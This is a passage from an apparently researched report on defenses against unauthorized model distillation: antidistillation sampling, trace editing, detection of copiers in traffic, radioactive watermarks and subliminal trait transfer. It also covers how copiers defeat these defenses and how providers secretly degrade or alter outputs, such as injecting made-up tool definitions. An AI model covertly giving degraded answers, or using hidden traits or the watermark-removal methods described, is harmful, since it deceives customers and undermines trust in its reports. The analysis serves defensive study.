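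In the main experiments, the teacher was a model with 7 billion weights distilled from R1, the proxy was a Qwen model with 3 billion, and the copier's student was a Llama model about the same size as the proxy. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, the teacher could keep 70% accuracy while the student ended up worse than before it trained on the traces. Savani and colleagues also tried raising the temperature, which makes the text more random, but they had to let the teacher's accuracy fall to 20% to do as much damage to the student.

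Even so, a drop to 70% is a large loss of accuracy for the teacher. Other groups put its normal accuracy on these problems at 87% to 91%, so its share of wrong answers would rise from roughly one in ten to three in ten. A milder setting kept the teacher at 80% and reduced the student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%. Zico Kolter, who worked on the method, gave those figures in a talk, *Antidistillation Sampling* (Kolter, 2025), and said the method was "not a practical approach yet by any means". He also expected that copiers could get around it. He was interested partly for safety reasons, because he wants closed models to stay ahead of open ones long enough for people to study what they can do.

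The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on the proxy. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) replaced the 3-billion-weight proxy with a smaller model from the same family without changing $\lambda$. The teacher's accuracy fell from 82% to 21%, and they had to halve $\lambda$ to restore it. A provider would have to retune the method whenever it changed the teacher or the proxy.

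### Traces that look damaged

The text can become strange in ways that the accuracy figures don't measure. Kolter showed mostly sensible traces in which names of computer protocols turned up in a problem about schoolchildren's money. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found ADS traces that switched languages partway through an English problem or broke into meaningless fragments, and then gave the right answer. They call this "anti-distillation hacking", because a defense can score well on teacher accuracy while ruining the reasoning readers wanted to see. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, counted about 600 repeated tokens in an average ADS trace and judged 59% of the trace to have no meaningful content.

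Defects like these annoy customers and let a copier see that the provider has tampered with the text. Dao and colleagues try to avoid them with a method they call CALA. They train a small add-on that adjusts the teacher's token scores, and they penalize it for moving far from the tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability. CALA needs the proxy student only during this training, so it runs much faster than ADS. Generating one batch of text took 25.8 seconds without a defense, 31.5 seconds with CALA and 89.2 seconds with ADS.

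CALA protects a little better than ADS at the same teacher accuracy. With the teacher at about 79% on GSM8K, the student reached 47.3% under CALA and 50.4% under ADS. An automatic judge also rated CALA's text as more fluent, though fluent text can still contain bad reasoning. In a blinded audit of 100 traces, 36 of CALA's 50 were strictly valid, compared with 31 of 50 for ADS, a difference that could easily be chance. The audit included no undefended traces, so it's unclear how many of CALA's 14 failures came from the defense rather than the teacher's ordinary mistakes.

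### Editing the trace afterward

A provider can also edit the reasoning trace after the teacher finishes its response. This leaves the final answer intact, so the teacher's accuracy need not fall. How much the customer loses depends on what the editing removes.

PART, the method that Ding and colleagues proposed as an alternative to summaries, tries to exploit a difference between people and models. When a student trains on a token, the size of the correction depends on how unlikely the student thought that token was. For a student with probabilities $p_i$ and an actual next token $y$, the squared size of the gradient on its token scores is

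$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

If the student is choosing between two tokens and gives the right one a probability of 90%, this comes to 0.02. At 5% it is 1.8, or 90 times as much. Ding and colleagues noticed that expressions such as "Hmm" and "Wait" stay improbable throughout training, so they influence the student heavily even though they seem to tell a reader very little. PART removes them and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that support it, as a textbook states a lemma before its proof. People can follow reasoning in that order, but a model that has to write the conclusion first can't use the steps to work it out.

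A small editing model rewrites the traces, adding about 4% to the computation of a large reasoning model such as R1. Ding and colleagues asked 31 people to compare edited traces with originals and summaries. Most considered the edited and original traces about equally informative, and they clearly preferred the edited traces to summaries. But the protection was weak, and a serious competitor would probably still want the data. A 32-billion-weight student scored 54.2% on AIME 2024 after training on the original traces and 46.9% after training on the edited ones, a difference of about two problems out of 30.

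The deleted words may also matter more to readers than Ding and colleagues assume. Hartman and colleagues draw on earlier research into "thought anchors", sentences with an unusually strong influence on the rest of a trace. In these sentences, the model often expresses doubt or says it will check something. Someone auditing an answer would want to know that the model had doubted its exchange rate. Hartman and colleagues' own defense, TARS, uses the model's internal attention patterns to find these anchors and deletes up to 30 of them. It removes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans and self-checks, and leaves the problem and the final answer unchanged.

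Deleting a few sentences from a trace does little harm to the text. On GSM8K, a judge model rated the original traces 4.89 out of 5 and traces without five sentences 4.68. The score fell to 3.12 with ten deletions and 1.73 with fifteen, because traces for such easy problems are short and little text remained. Longer traces for harder problems scored higher, at 3.32 after fifteen deletions. The students got worse with more deletions, so a provider that wants strong protection has to accept traces with large gaps.

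Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, report much larger effects. They had one language model rewrite another's traces and used a third to search for rewriting instructions, keeping those that did the most damage to a set of proxy students. Student accuracy fell by up to 61.3%, which appears to mean percentage points. On GSM8K, the Llama student's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose from 88.8% to 91.6%.

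Both results are less impressive than they seem. The teacher improved because the rewriting model, which had about 120 billion weights to the teacher's 7 billion, corrected its mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no better one to correct it. Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues had published and found that the median length had fallen from 240 words to 2, with almost three-quarters having five words or fewer. In a separate experiment, Allouah and colleagues trained the same type of student on questions and answers without any reasoning, and it scored 3.4%. The rewriting seems to have worked mainly by removing the reasoning, which a provider can do more simply by not showing it.

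*Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) keeps more text but makes it hard to learn from. A small model reduces the trace to a skeleton of claims and the links between them. Software then merges some of the steps, and the teacher rewrites the skeleton as prose. The Llama student scored 66.3% on GSM8K after training on the original traces and 44.3% after training on the bare skeletons. Turning the skeletons back into prose reduced this to 24.5%, and merging steps as well reduced it to 19.0%.

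Li and colleagues drew on cognitive load theory, which advises teachers to avoid wordy, indirect explanations that distract students from the reasoning. Their method does the reverse, with instructions that call for dense, formal prose that withholds intermediate steps. A judge model still rated the text nearly as natural as the original, but it was rating qualities such as smoothness and coherence. A customer who wants to learn how to solve a problem or find an error in the reasoning faces the same obstacles as the student model.

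The table compares the methods. The scores are for the 3-billion-weight Llama student on GSM8K, except PART's, which are for a 32-billion-weight student on AIME 2024. The ADS accuracies come from Li and colleagues' tests.

| Method | Student accuracy (%) | Teacher accuracy (%) | Readability | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | 66.3 → 28.4 | 90.7 → 71.7 | Naturalness score 27–47% lower across three benchmarks | About 3 times normal generation time |
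| PART | 54.2 → 46.9 | Answers unchanged | Most readers saw little loss of information | About 4% more computation |
| Trace rewriting | 57.7 → 8.6 | 88.8 → 91.6 | Median trace cut from 240 words to 2 | One pass through a rewriting model |
| Answer-then-Edit | 66.3 → 19.0 | Answers unchanged | Naturalness score at most 6.2% lower, but steps deliberately obscured | About twice normal processing |

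In these tests, the method that kept the most information for readers also protected the least against distillation. This trade-off may not always hold, but it is to be expected if people and student models learn from much the same things.

### Students that choose what to learn from

Most of these scores are for a naive copier who trains on all the collected traces equally. Allouah and colleagues instead model distillation as a game. The provider changes its outputs without moving too far from the original teacher, and the copier then chooses which outputs to emphasize in training but can't invent new ones. Their "adaptive" student estimates how much each trace would help it with the target task and gives the most helpful ones more weight. It doesn't send extra requests or rewrite any traces.

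| Teacher on GSM8K | Teacher accuracy (%) | Naive student (%) | Adaptive student (%) | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| ADS | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |

ADS looks worthwhile against the naive student, which loses 23 points of accuracy compared with learning from an undefended teacher, while the provider's own customers lose 5. But the adaptive student loses only 5 points, about as much as the customers do, and generation takes nearly three times as long. Results on MATH, a set of competition problems, were noisier but similar. Under both defenses, the naive student scored 9% and the adaptive one 13%.

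The third row of the table is a cheaper defense that Allouah and colleagues derived from the same game. They reasoned that the most instructive text for a student is text that the teacher considers likely and the student doesn't. The provider can therefore mix the teacher's probabilities with those of a proxy student:

$$\pi_{\text{released}} \propto \pi_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\gamma}\;\pi_{\text{proxy}}^{\,\gamma}$$

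This is called a product of experts because it multiplies the two models' probabilities. The teacher in the earlier example gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a proxy gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the mixture is about 0.32, 0.46 and 0.22 with $\gamma = 0.65$, the value behind the GSM8K scores above. The teacher's most likely token now ranks second, behind one to which both models give substantial probability. The provider runs the proxy only once per token and needs no gradients.

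A token that has a high probability under both models is also less likely to be gibberish. A judge model rated more of these traces than ADS traces as easy to audit, and its ratings agreed fairly well with a person's on a sample of 30. But the mixture means the provider is selling text written partly by a much weaker model, which at this setting has more influence than the teacher. That is tolerable for grade-school problems, but this experiment can't show whether a frontier model could do its hardest work under the same handicap.

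Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, reached a similar conclusion about ADS using a different approach. They argue that a claim of protection means little unless it specifies how many requests the copier can make, how many different prompts it has, and which API features it can use. They then varied these assumptions. A simple clean-up of the collected text, which required no extra requests, recovered much of the reported loss. It also reversed the original headline result, so that the student did better than before distillation at every setting that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy. With twice as many requests, the three mildest settings offered almost no protection, and one additional API feature weakened the rest.

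Limiting requests doesn't easily stop a copier from making up for worse answers by asking again. Libon and colleagues point out that a defense that makes answers worse also forces honest customers to ask again. A provider has to allow for those repeated requests, and a copier can use the same allowance. The more the defense damages the answers, the larger the allowance has to be.

Some defenses have survived adaptive tests chosen by their inventors. Ma and colleagues tried paraphrasing their rewritten traces and giving extra weight to the important steps, and both made the student worse. That would make sense if the traces contained almost no reasoning to recover. Hartman and colleagues found that TARS withstood two attacks that helped students trained on ADS text. Dao and colleagues had mixed results with CALA. At the strongest setting, an automatic filter raised the student's score from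 34.2% to 44.6%, leaving CALA less protective than ADS. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a defense that corrupts the style of the traces and reports that a paraphrasing program failed to repair them, but it calls paraphrasing a "legacy" attack.

Further training with RL could undo more of the damage, as it erased the advantage of hidden traces in the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues. They also tested ADS at three strengths, but their student had only half a billion weights, so the results may not apply to a large lab.

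Almost all this research uses a teacher with 7 billion weights and students with 3 billion or fewer, and tests them on mathematics and general knowledge. A large student might be better at ignoring damaged text, or it might learn the damage more thoroughly. Ma and colleagues suspect the latter because the damaged text hurt their stronger students more. Few studies test programming or long agent tasks, the abilities that the accused labs mostly wanted to copy.

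### What companies deploy and what the government advises

Libon and colleagues write that several major providers already change their outputs to hinder copying, but their examples are milder than ADS. In most of them, the provider replaces the model's reasoning with a summary. The exception comes from leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to an analysis that Libon and colleagues cite, Anthropic's API added made-up tool definitions to the instructions in some sessions without telling the customer. A tool definition describes an outside function that a model can call. A student trained on logs of those sessions would presumably learn to call tools that don't exist, which would mislead a copier without directly making the customer's answer worse.

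The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that companies take three immediate actions, one of which is to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" so that copying is less worthwhile. Most of the research methods change every user's text, so they have to keep the damage small. A provider that alters only suspects' responses can damage them much more without most customers noticing.

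The advisory also says that Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". If so, the changes have to be subtle enough to get past an expert, so an ordinary customer who received the altered text by mistake would be unlikely to notice.

### When the suspect is an honest customer

A company might open an account to extract payment terms from 200,000 old contracts and immediately use its full allowance. The advisory lists maximum use from a new account as a warning sign, so the provider might respond by applying ADS at the mild setting that lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 points. If accuracy on the contracts fell by the same amount, the company would get about 10,000 more wrong answers. It would pay the normal price for them and would probably blame its own instructions or the model's ordinary limitations.

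A wrongful ban also hurts a customer, but the customer knows at once and can complain or go elsewhere. Secret degradation makes people rely on work that the provider has deliberately made worse. The result may be a faulty program, a mistaken legal summary or bad medical information. Independent researchers are at particular risk because testing a model can involve sending it thousands of similar prompts, and they could unknowingly publish results about a degraded version. Once a provider is known to do this, even customers it never suspected have to wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate.

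Altered outputs can also harm people who have no account with the provider. If Anthropic had altered its replies to the accounts through which Moonshot allegedly relayed its customers' requests, those customers would have received worse answers, even though they had done nothing wrong and had no way to know whom to ask about it.

The case for secrecy is that a visible response also alerts the copier. A blocked lab can open new accounts and avoid the behavior that exposed it, whereas a lab that receives subtly damaged text may spend weeks collecting it and train a model on it before noticing. That advantage would justify some risk if the damage were reliable, but the tests against adaptive students suggest that a careful copier can recover much of what it lost. Most customers don't check their data for damage, so they are less likely to escape the harm than labs that do.

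Visible refusal is the simplest alternative. The provider declines the request or suspends the account and says that it suspects distillation, without revealing which signal it used. An honest customer can then object, while a copier learns only that the provider suspects it. This approach avoids deliberately giving anyone a wrong answer, but it may be only a small setback for a copier with thousands of accounts, so a provider may need other measures as well.

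A provider could instead secretly degrade outputs only when it is nearly certain that a customer is copying its model. This would protect most honest customers if the provider can identify copiers accurately, but it also weakens the case for secrecy, because the provider could close the account. It would have to explain why misleading the copier is better than stopping it, and it would still have to consider the effect on the copier's own customers.

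Customers can't appeal if they don't know that the provider altered their replies. To make appeals meaningful, the provider would have to tell customers afterward which replies it altered, perhaps once an investigation had ended, and refund the charges. It could also keep a record of every altered reply for an outside auditor. Late notice is better than none, but it comes after the customer has acted on the answers.

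Some changes avoid the problem by treating all customers alike. A provider could apply a mild method such as PART to all displayed reasoning and say so in its documentation. Customers would know that the trace was edited, and researchers could measure what the editing removed. Hartman and colleagues also mention a 2026 proposal called lossless antidistillation sampling, in which similar prompts from different accounts share the same random choices. Each customer sees normal text, but a copier who spreads requests over many accounts should get less variety. If this works in practice, it could make large-scale copying less productive without making any individual's answers worse.

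## Detecting distillation in traffic and in finished models

A provider that wants to block copiers, or to send altered text only to them, first has to find them among its other customers. While the copying is going on, the evidence is in the requests and the accounts that send them, which only the provider and its business partners can see. Later, the student model may carry traces of its teacher. Outsiders can look for these traces too, although the best tests need a secret key that the provider holds.

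### Innocent requests, suspicious campaigns

In its February post, Anthropic describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Many businesses might make the same request. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every copying method it lists, such as having a model grade answers or write practice data, also has benign uses.

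Sometimes all of an account's traffic looks innocent. The 16,000 prompts that OpenAI saw on July 24 and 25 came from about 4,000 users, or about four each. Johnson reports that the prompts stood out because they fit a similar pattern. By July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users, though it is not sure they all belonged to one operation. At Alibaba's reported peak, by contrast, each account sent about 850 requests a day. A provider that checked only its heaviest users would have found Alibaba's accounts but missed the July campaign.

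The table lists signals that Anthropic and the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory describe, along with honest customers who would also produce them.

| Signal | Why it suggests copying | Who else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Many near-identical prompts | A training set needs thousands of examples in one format | A researcher running a benchmark |
| Narrow focus on a valuable skill | The copier collects what its own model lacks | A company that sells a coding tool |
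| Synchronized activity across accounts | Software is spreading one job over many accounts | A class of students with the same assignment |
| Shared payment details | One buyer controls all the accounts | A university paying for its staff |
| Heavy use for the price of the subscription | Several people share a plan meant for one | An enthusiast who runs coding agents all night |
| Maximum use from the first day | The buyer arrived with a finished list of prompts | A business moving its product from another provider |
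| Traffic on the scale of a large enterprise | The account is feeding a data pipeline | A startup whose app has suddenly become popular |

The agencies included the subscription signal because, they write, Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developer teams. Anthropic also noticed that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Groups of supposedly unrelated accounts rarely switch together, though many honest customers also switch quickly.

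### Combining the signals

Usually, a classifier first scores each request on its own. Anthropic's classifiers look especially for attempts to extract reasoning, and its own experiments help explain why. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an October article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that a student model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Anthropic considers its extraction classifier nearly as good as the one that keeps Claude from helping to develop biological weapons. It lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning.

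Clustering software then links accounts that share a payment card, a network address or an unusual prompt template. Accounts controlled by one copier tend to form dense groups. A shared card is a stronger link than a shared address, because thousands of strangers may use the same mobile network address but very few share a card. OpenAI also compares the characteristics of requests and accounts to find links. 日本時事新聞 reports that when OpenAI decides a group has broken the rules, it acts against all the accounts together.

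Copiers can make these groups harder to identify. Anthropic found Moonshot harder to recognize because it used several types of account, and some proxy networks mix copiers' requests with those of other customers. The agencies say some services automatically obscure the data identifying the user when they pass requests to several providers.

Human reviewers can consider things the software missed. They can read a sample of a group's prompts, judge whether the replies would add up to a training set, and check whether the accounts belong to a known university or testing company. Review is slow, so the earlier stages have to narrow the suspects to a number people can handle.

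### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms when copiers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 are distilling. Its classifier catches 95% of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts. (All these figures are invented.) The chance that a flagged account belongs to a copier is

$$\frac{0.95\times 5{,}000}{0.95\times 5{,}000+0.001\times 9{,}995{,}000}=\frac{4{,}750}{14{,}745}\approx 32\%$$

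The classifier flags 4,750 copiers and about 10,000 honest customers, so a provider that banned all flagged accounts would be wrong about two times out of three. Reviewing every flagged account at 20 minutes each would take about 4,900 hours.

Now suppose that 90% of the flagged copiers and 2% of the flagged honest accounts belong to a suspicious cluster. Reviewers then examine the clustered accounts and clear 80% of the honest ones and 5% of the copiers.

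| After this stage | Copiers still suspected | Honest accounts still suspected | Copiers as a share of suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks yet | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 0.05% |
| Classifier | 4,750 | 9,995 | 32% |
| Clustering | 4,275 | 200 | 96% |
| Human review | 4,061 | 40 | 99% |

Each stage multiplies the odds that a suspect is a copier. The odds start at 1 to 1,999. A copier is 950 times as likely as an honest customer to be flagged by the classifier, and a flagged copier is 45 times as likely as a flagged honest customer to belong to a cluster. Together, these bring the odds to about 21 to 1. But this screening misses 939 copiers, or 19% of the total.

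The second signal improves detection only if it adds new information. A testing company might trip the classifier because its prompts are repetitive, and then form a cluster because its staff all send those prompts. If enough customers were like this that 30% of false alarms survived clustering, about 3,000 honest accounts would remain flagged, and copiers' share of flagged accounts would fall from 96% to 59%. Mistakes would also affect whole groups of customers, since the 40 honest accounts left at the end might be the entire staff of one small laboratory.

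A low error rate per request can still mean frequent errors per customer. At 0.1%, the upper limit Anthropic gives for its classifier, a business that sends 1,000 requests a day would have one wrongly blocked every day on average. A provider can't treat a single blocked request as proof of copying. Requiring several blocked requests helps only partly, because whatever made one of a customer's requests look suspicious probably affects the others.

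### What the companies report

OpenAI detected several unauthorized distillation campaigns on its platform in 2026, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). The company took action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose sharply over the summer. 日本時事新聞 adds that OpenAI plans to describe another campaign it recently stopped.

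These numbers show that enforcement is large, but not what share of the copying OpenAI finds. The weekly count could rise because detection improved, because copiers opened more accounts, or because OpenAI began acting on weaker evidence. The numbers also come without an error rate. If OpenAI acted against 10,000 accounts in a week and was right about 99% of them, it would still have penalized 100 honest customers.

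Anthropic has reportedly banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some within two hours of the start of an attack. Fast bans limit how much each account can collect. At the rate of Alibaba's busiest day, an account would complete about 70 exchanges in two hours, so collecting a thousand would take about 14 accounts and collecting 800,000 would take more than 11,000. Fast detection can therefore make a large dataset harder to collect, but collecting a small one like s1's remains feasible.

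Finding copiers also costs the provider money, because copiers are often paying customers. Anthropic said in October that it had given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic, and it acknowledged that the industry's incentives favor doing nothing. If a provider reports few copiers, it may have few or may not have looked hard for them.

### Customers who resemble copiers

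Independent evaluators can look like copiers because they send thousands of similar prompts. They may also have good reason to hide their identity, so that the provider can't give them better answers than ordinary customers get, but hiding it makes their accounts look even more like a copier's.

Customers who generate synthetic data are even harder to tell apart. A hospital might generate 50,000 fictional patient letters to train a small program that sorts its mail. Academic projects such as Olmo also train on closed models' replies. The hospital, the academic project and a covert competitor may all send the same requests and differ only in how they use the replies, which the provider doesn't see. A provider could ask customers to declare such projects in advance, which would help honest customers explain themselves, but a copier could lie.

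Detection also conflicts with privacy. Some customers, such as banks and law firms, insist that the provider not keep their prompts and replies. A classifier can still score each request as it passes, and the provider can keep the score, the time and the billing details. But a distillation campaign often becomes recognizable only when investigators compare many accounts over several weeks. If they identify a new pattern, they can't search for it in earlier conversations that the provider didn't keep. And if the software flags an honest customer with such an agreement, the reviewer has no text that could clear the customer.

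The provider could instead keep a compressed fingerprint of each prompt, detailed enough to match similar prompts but not to reconstruct them. This would preserve some ability to find distillation campaigns, but the contract would have to allow it, because the fingerprints are derived from material the customer asked the provider not to store. A provider without this information has to rely more on payment and network data, the signals that proxy resellers are best at disguising.

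### Sharing indicators

The copiers the agencies describe spread their work across several companies' models and cloud platforms, and can switch automatically when one route closes. Each provider therefore sees only part of a campaign. The agencies recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and the services that connect customers to them compare records. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities, and OpenAI shares its indicators with other providers. Useful indicators include network addresses, payment patterns and descriptions of unusual prompts.

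Large developers already have a channel for this in the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. Johnson reports that after the July campaign, OpenAI told the Forum and similar groups about the incident because other companies' models had the same vulnerability. Reporting a flaw this way lets every developer fix it without anyone identifying a customer.

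Sharing suspects can help more, but it also carries more risk. Suppose one provider sends another a list of network addresses, and 40% of the accounts using them at the second provider belong to copiers (also an invented figure). The second provider then starts from odds of 2 to 3 instead of 1 to 1,999, so it needs much less evidence of its own to decide confidently. But a mistaken entry on the list makes an honest evaluator a suspect at every company. If the second provider acts on the tip, the first may also mistake that action for independent confirmation. Each indicator should therefore come with its original evidence, and with an expiry date because a reseller's old address may pass to an innocent customer. Antitrust law also limits what competitors can exchange.

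Partners need consistent rules as well as shared information. OpenAI advises developers to align their enforcement standards with those of the companies that distribute their models. Otherwise, a group that loses access through the developer's own API can buy the same model from a cloud platform.

### A model that calls itself Claude

Tests of a finished model avoid many of these problems because they involve the student itself, not its developer's accounts. The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, including in five of eight attempts that one user posted. Many people took this as proof of copying.

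If a model says it is ChatGPT, that is weak evidence of distillation, because the web contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself that way. A model trained on web text can learn to say this without its developer sending OpenAI a request. xAI gave this explanation in 2023, when its Grok model refused a request by citing OpenAI's policies. A lab might also have used an open dataset that someone else had generated with ChatGPT.

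The name a model gives itself can also come from outside the model. A developer can set it in a standing instruction, and the NSA, CISA and FBI write that MiniMax tried to make Claude Code believe it was a MiniMax product. If Moonshot relayed requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a "Kimi" response that gave its name as Claude may have come from Claude.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tested models for contradictions about their identity and for similarity to other models' replies. Most of the well-known models they tested showed strong signs of distillation by these measures, and base models showed more than models with further training. That pattern would fit if much of the resemblance came from the original training text. It also fits the fact that developers can teach a model its proper name during fine-tuning. A model that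 names itself correctly may therefore have copied just as much as one that doesn't.

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that shared words and phrases were an unreliable guide to a student model's teacher, but recurring grammatical patterns were more informative. Their method chooses from a fixed list of candidate teachers. If the real teacher isn't on the list, the closest match may be mistaken for it. A student that learned from several teachers may not match any of them well.

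### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can get much stronger evidence by watermarking its text before anyone copies it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez et al., 2024) showed that a statistical watermark in a teacher model's output can leave a measurable trace in a student model trained on it.

In one common kind of watermark, software picks a new "green" set of tokens at each position, perhaps a quarter of the vocabulary. The choice looks random but is determined by a secret key and the last few tokens. The software then slightly raises the teacher's scores for green tokens. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find far more than a quarter. A student trained on this text sees the same preferences each time a short sequence recurs, and learns some of them.

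To test a suspect model, the provider has it generate text and counts the green tokens. If $\gamma$ is the green share of the vocabulary and $S$ of $n$ tokens are green, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{S-\gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

A model that never learned from the watermarked text should score near zero. If $\gamma$ is 0.25 and a suspect model produces 2,700 green tokens out of 10,000, or 27%, then $z$ is 4.6. A score at least that high would happen by chance about twice in a million tests. The same 27% in a sample of 1,000 tokens gives a $z$ of only 1.5, and a score at least that high would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

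The text needed grows quickly as the trace weakens. If the student's green share exceeds $\gamma$ by $\varepsilon$, the expected score reaches a chosen threshold $z$ at about

$$n\approx\frac{z^2\gamma(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, $z$ is about 4.3. Detecting a 2 percentage point excess of green tokens takes about 8,500 tokens, half a point takes 136,000, and a tenth of a point takes 3.4 million. The tester has to count each combination of a token and its preceding context only once. Otherwise a stock phrase containing green tokens would count thousands of times and could produce a false alarm.

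Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model write about 100,000 instructions and answers, then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text. With access to the student's weights, they detected the watermark at a significance level of one in 100,000 even when only 5% of the training text carried it. Access to the weights helps because the tester can feed the student chosen passages and examine its predictions directly. Many of the accused Chinese labs publish their weights, so this stronger test can be used on their models.

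A positive result would show that watermarked text entered the training data, but not how it got there. The developer may have bought logs, used a public dataset or collected text that honest customers had posted online. To trace the route, a provider could give each account its own watermark key, but using one key for a whole suspected cluster of accounts is more realistic. If 1,000 accounts with separate keys contributed equally and each trace weakened in proportion, each would be a thousandth as strong as a shared watermark and would take about a million times as much text to detect.

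Watermarks also work poorly where the teacher model has few possible wordings to choose from, as in much arithmetic and code, and code is among the things copiers most want. Providers also can't use the test to detect training on text they didn't watermark. The published accusations against Chinese labs cite evidence from accounts and traffic, not a watermark found in a finished model.

Copiers can also defeat the test. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found two ways to remove the inherited watermark completely, one of which left the student's acquired knowledge intact. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove that a model wasn't distilled, though a strong one is still good evidence against a copier who took no precautions.

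The more recent *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the trace easier for a student model to learn. It adapts antidistillation sampling, which uses a proxy student to find tokens that would harm a student's training, and instead looks for tokens that will make the fingerprint most detectable after training. On grade-school math and general conversation, it gave stronger detection than earlier watermarks for the same loss of quality, even when the provider didn't know the student's architecture. This is gentler on honest customers than antidistillation sampling, because the provider needs to change the text only enough to recognize it later. The provider would still have to show that the changes do no harm on difficult work.

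### Hidden traits and shared starting points

Models can also pass on traits that no reader could find in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a GPT-4.1 nano model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers in the required format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these examples. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

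The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so a provider can't rely on planting a harmless preference as a fingerprint and looking for it in rivals' models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial weights.

Some algebra explains why the starting point matters. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its new trait, and let the matrix $J$ describe how small changes in weights alter the model's outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student starts from the same weights and takes one small training step toward those outputs, minimizing squared error, its weights change by $\Delta_S=\alpha J^\top J\Delta_T$, where $\alpha$ is a small positive number. The two changes therefore satisfy

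$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\alpha\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student can't move away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about, and will normally move closer to it. The student can then pick up the teacher's preference for owls along with the number sequences. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, a different matrix relates its weights to its outputs, and the guarantee no longer holds.

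A lab that trains its own base model on Claude's replies would therefore be unlikely to inherit a hidden preference of this kind. It could still learn anything visible in the text, including Claude's style, its stated opinions and a watermark, because the word patterns carry those. Hidden traits might be more useful as evidence if two startups built on the same open Qwen model and one accused the other of training on its outputs. Even then, a negative result would be only weak evidence that no such training took place, because Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that small changes to the wording of the prompts usually suppressed the effect.

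## Restricting who may use a model and for what

A provider that finds someone copying its model relies on its contract for grounds to act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI, the business that now sells xAI's Grok models, all forbid customers from using their models to build certain rivals, and all limit who may become a customer. A lab that opens accounts with stolen cards ignores both kinds of rule, so the exact wording matters most to honest customers, who follow them.

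### What counts as competing

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement for businesses forbids using outputs "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI’s products and services". As exceptions, customers may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service, and may train a model that mainly sorts or classifies data if they don't distribute or sell it. The usage policy of November 2026 added the broader ban on building substitutes. But under the 2025 agreement, policy changes don't apply to order forms that both sides had already signed, so some large customers may keep the older rules until they renew.

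Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* go further in one respect, forbidding customers from using Claude to build any competing product or service, including to train competing models. Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train classifiers, search tools and summarizers on Claude's outputs, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. The article contradicts itself, because it also prohibits using outputs as "training targets for models", which are the texts a model learns to reproduce. Anyone who trains a summarizer on Claude's summaries is using them as training targets.

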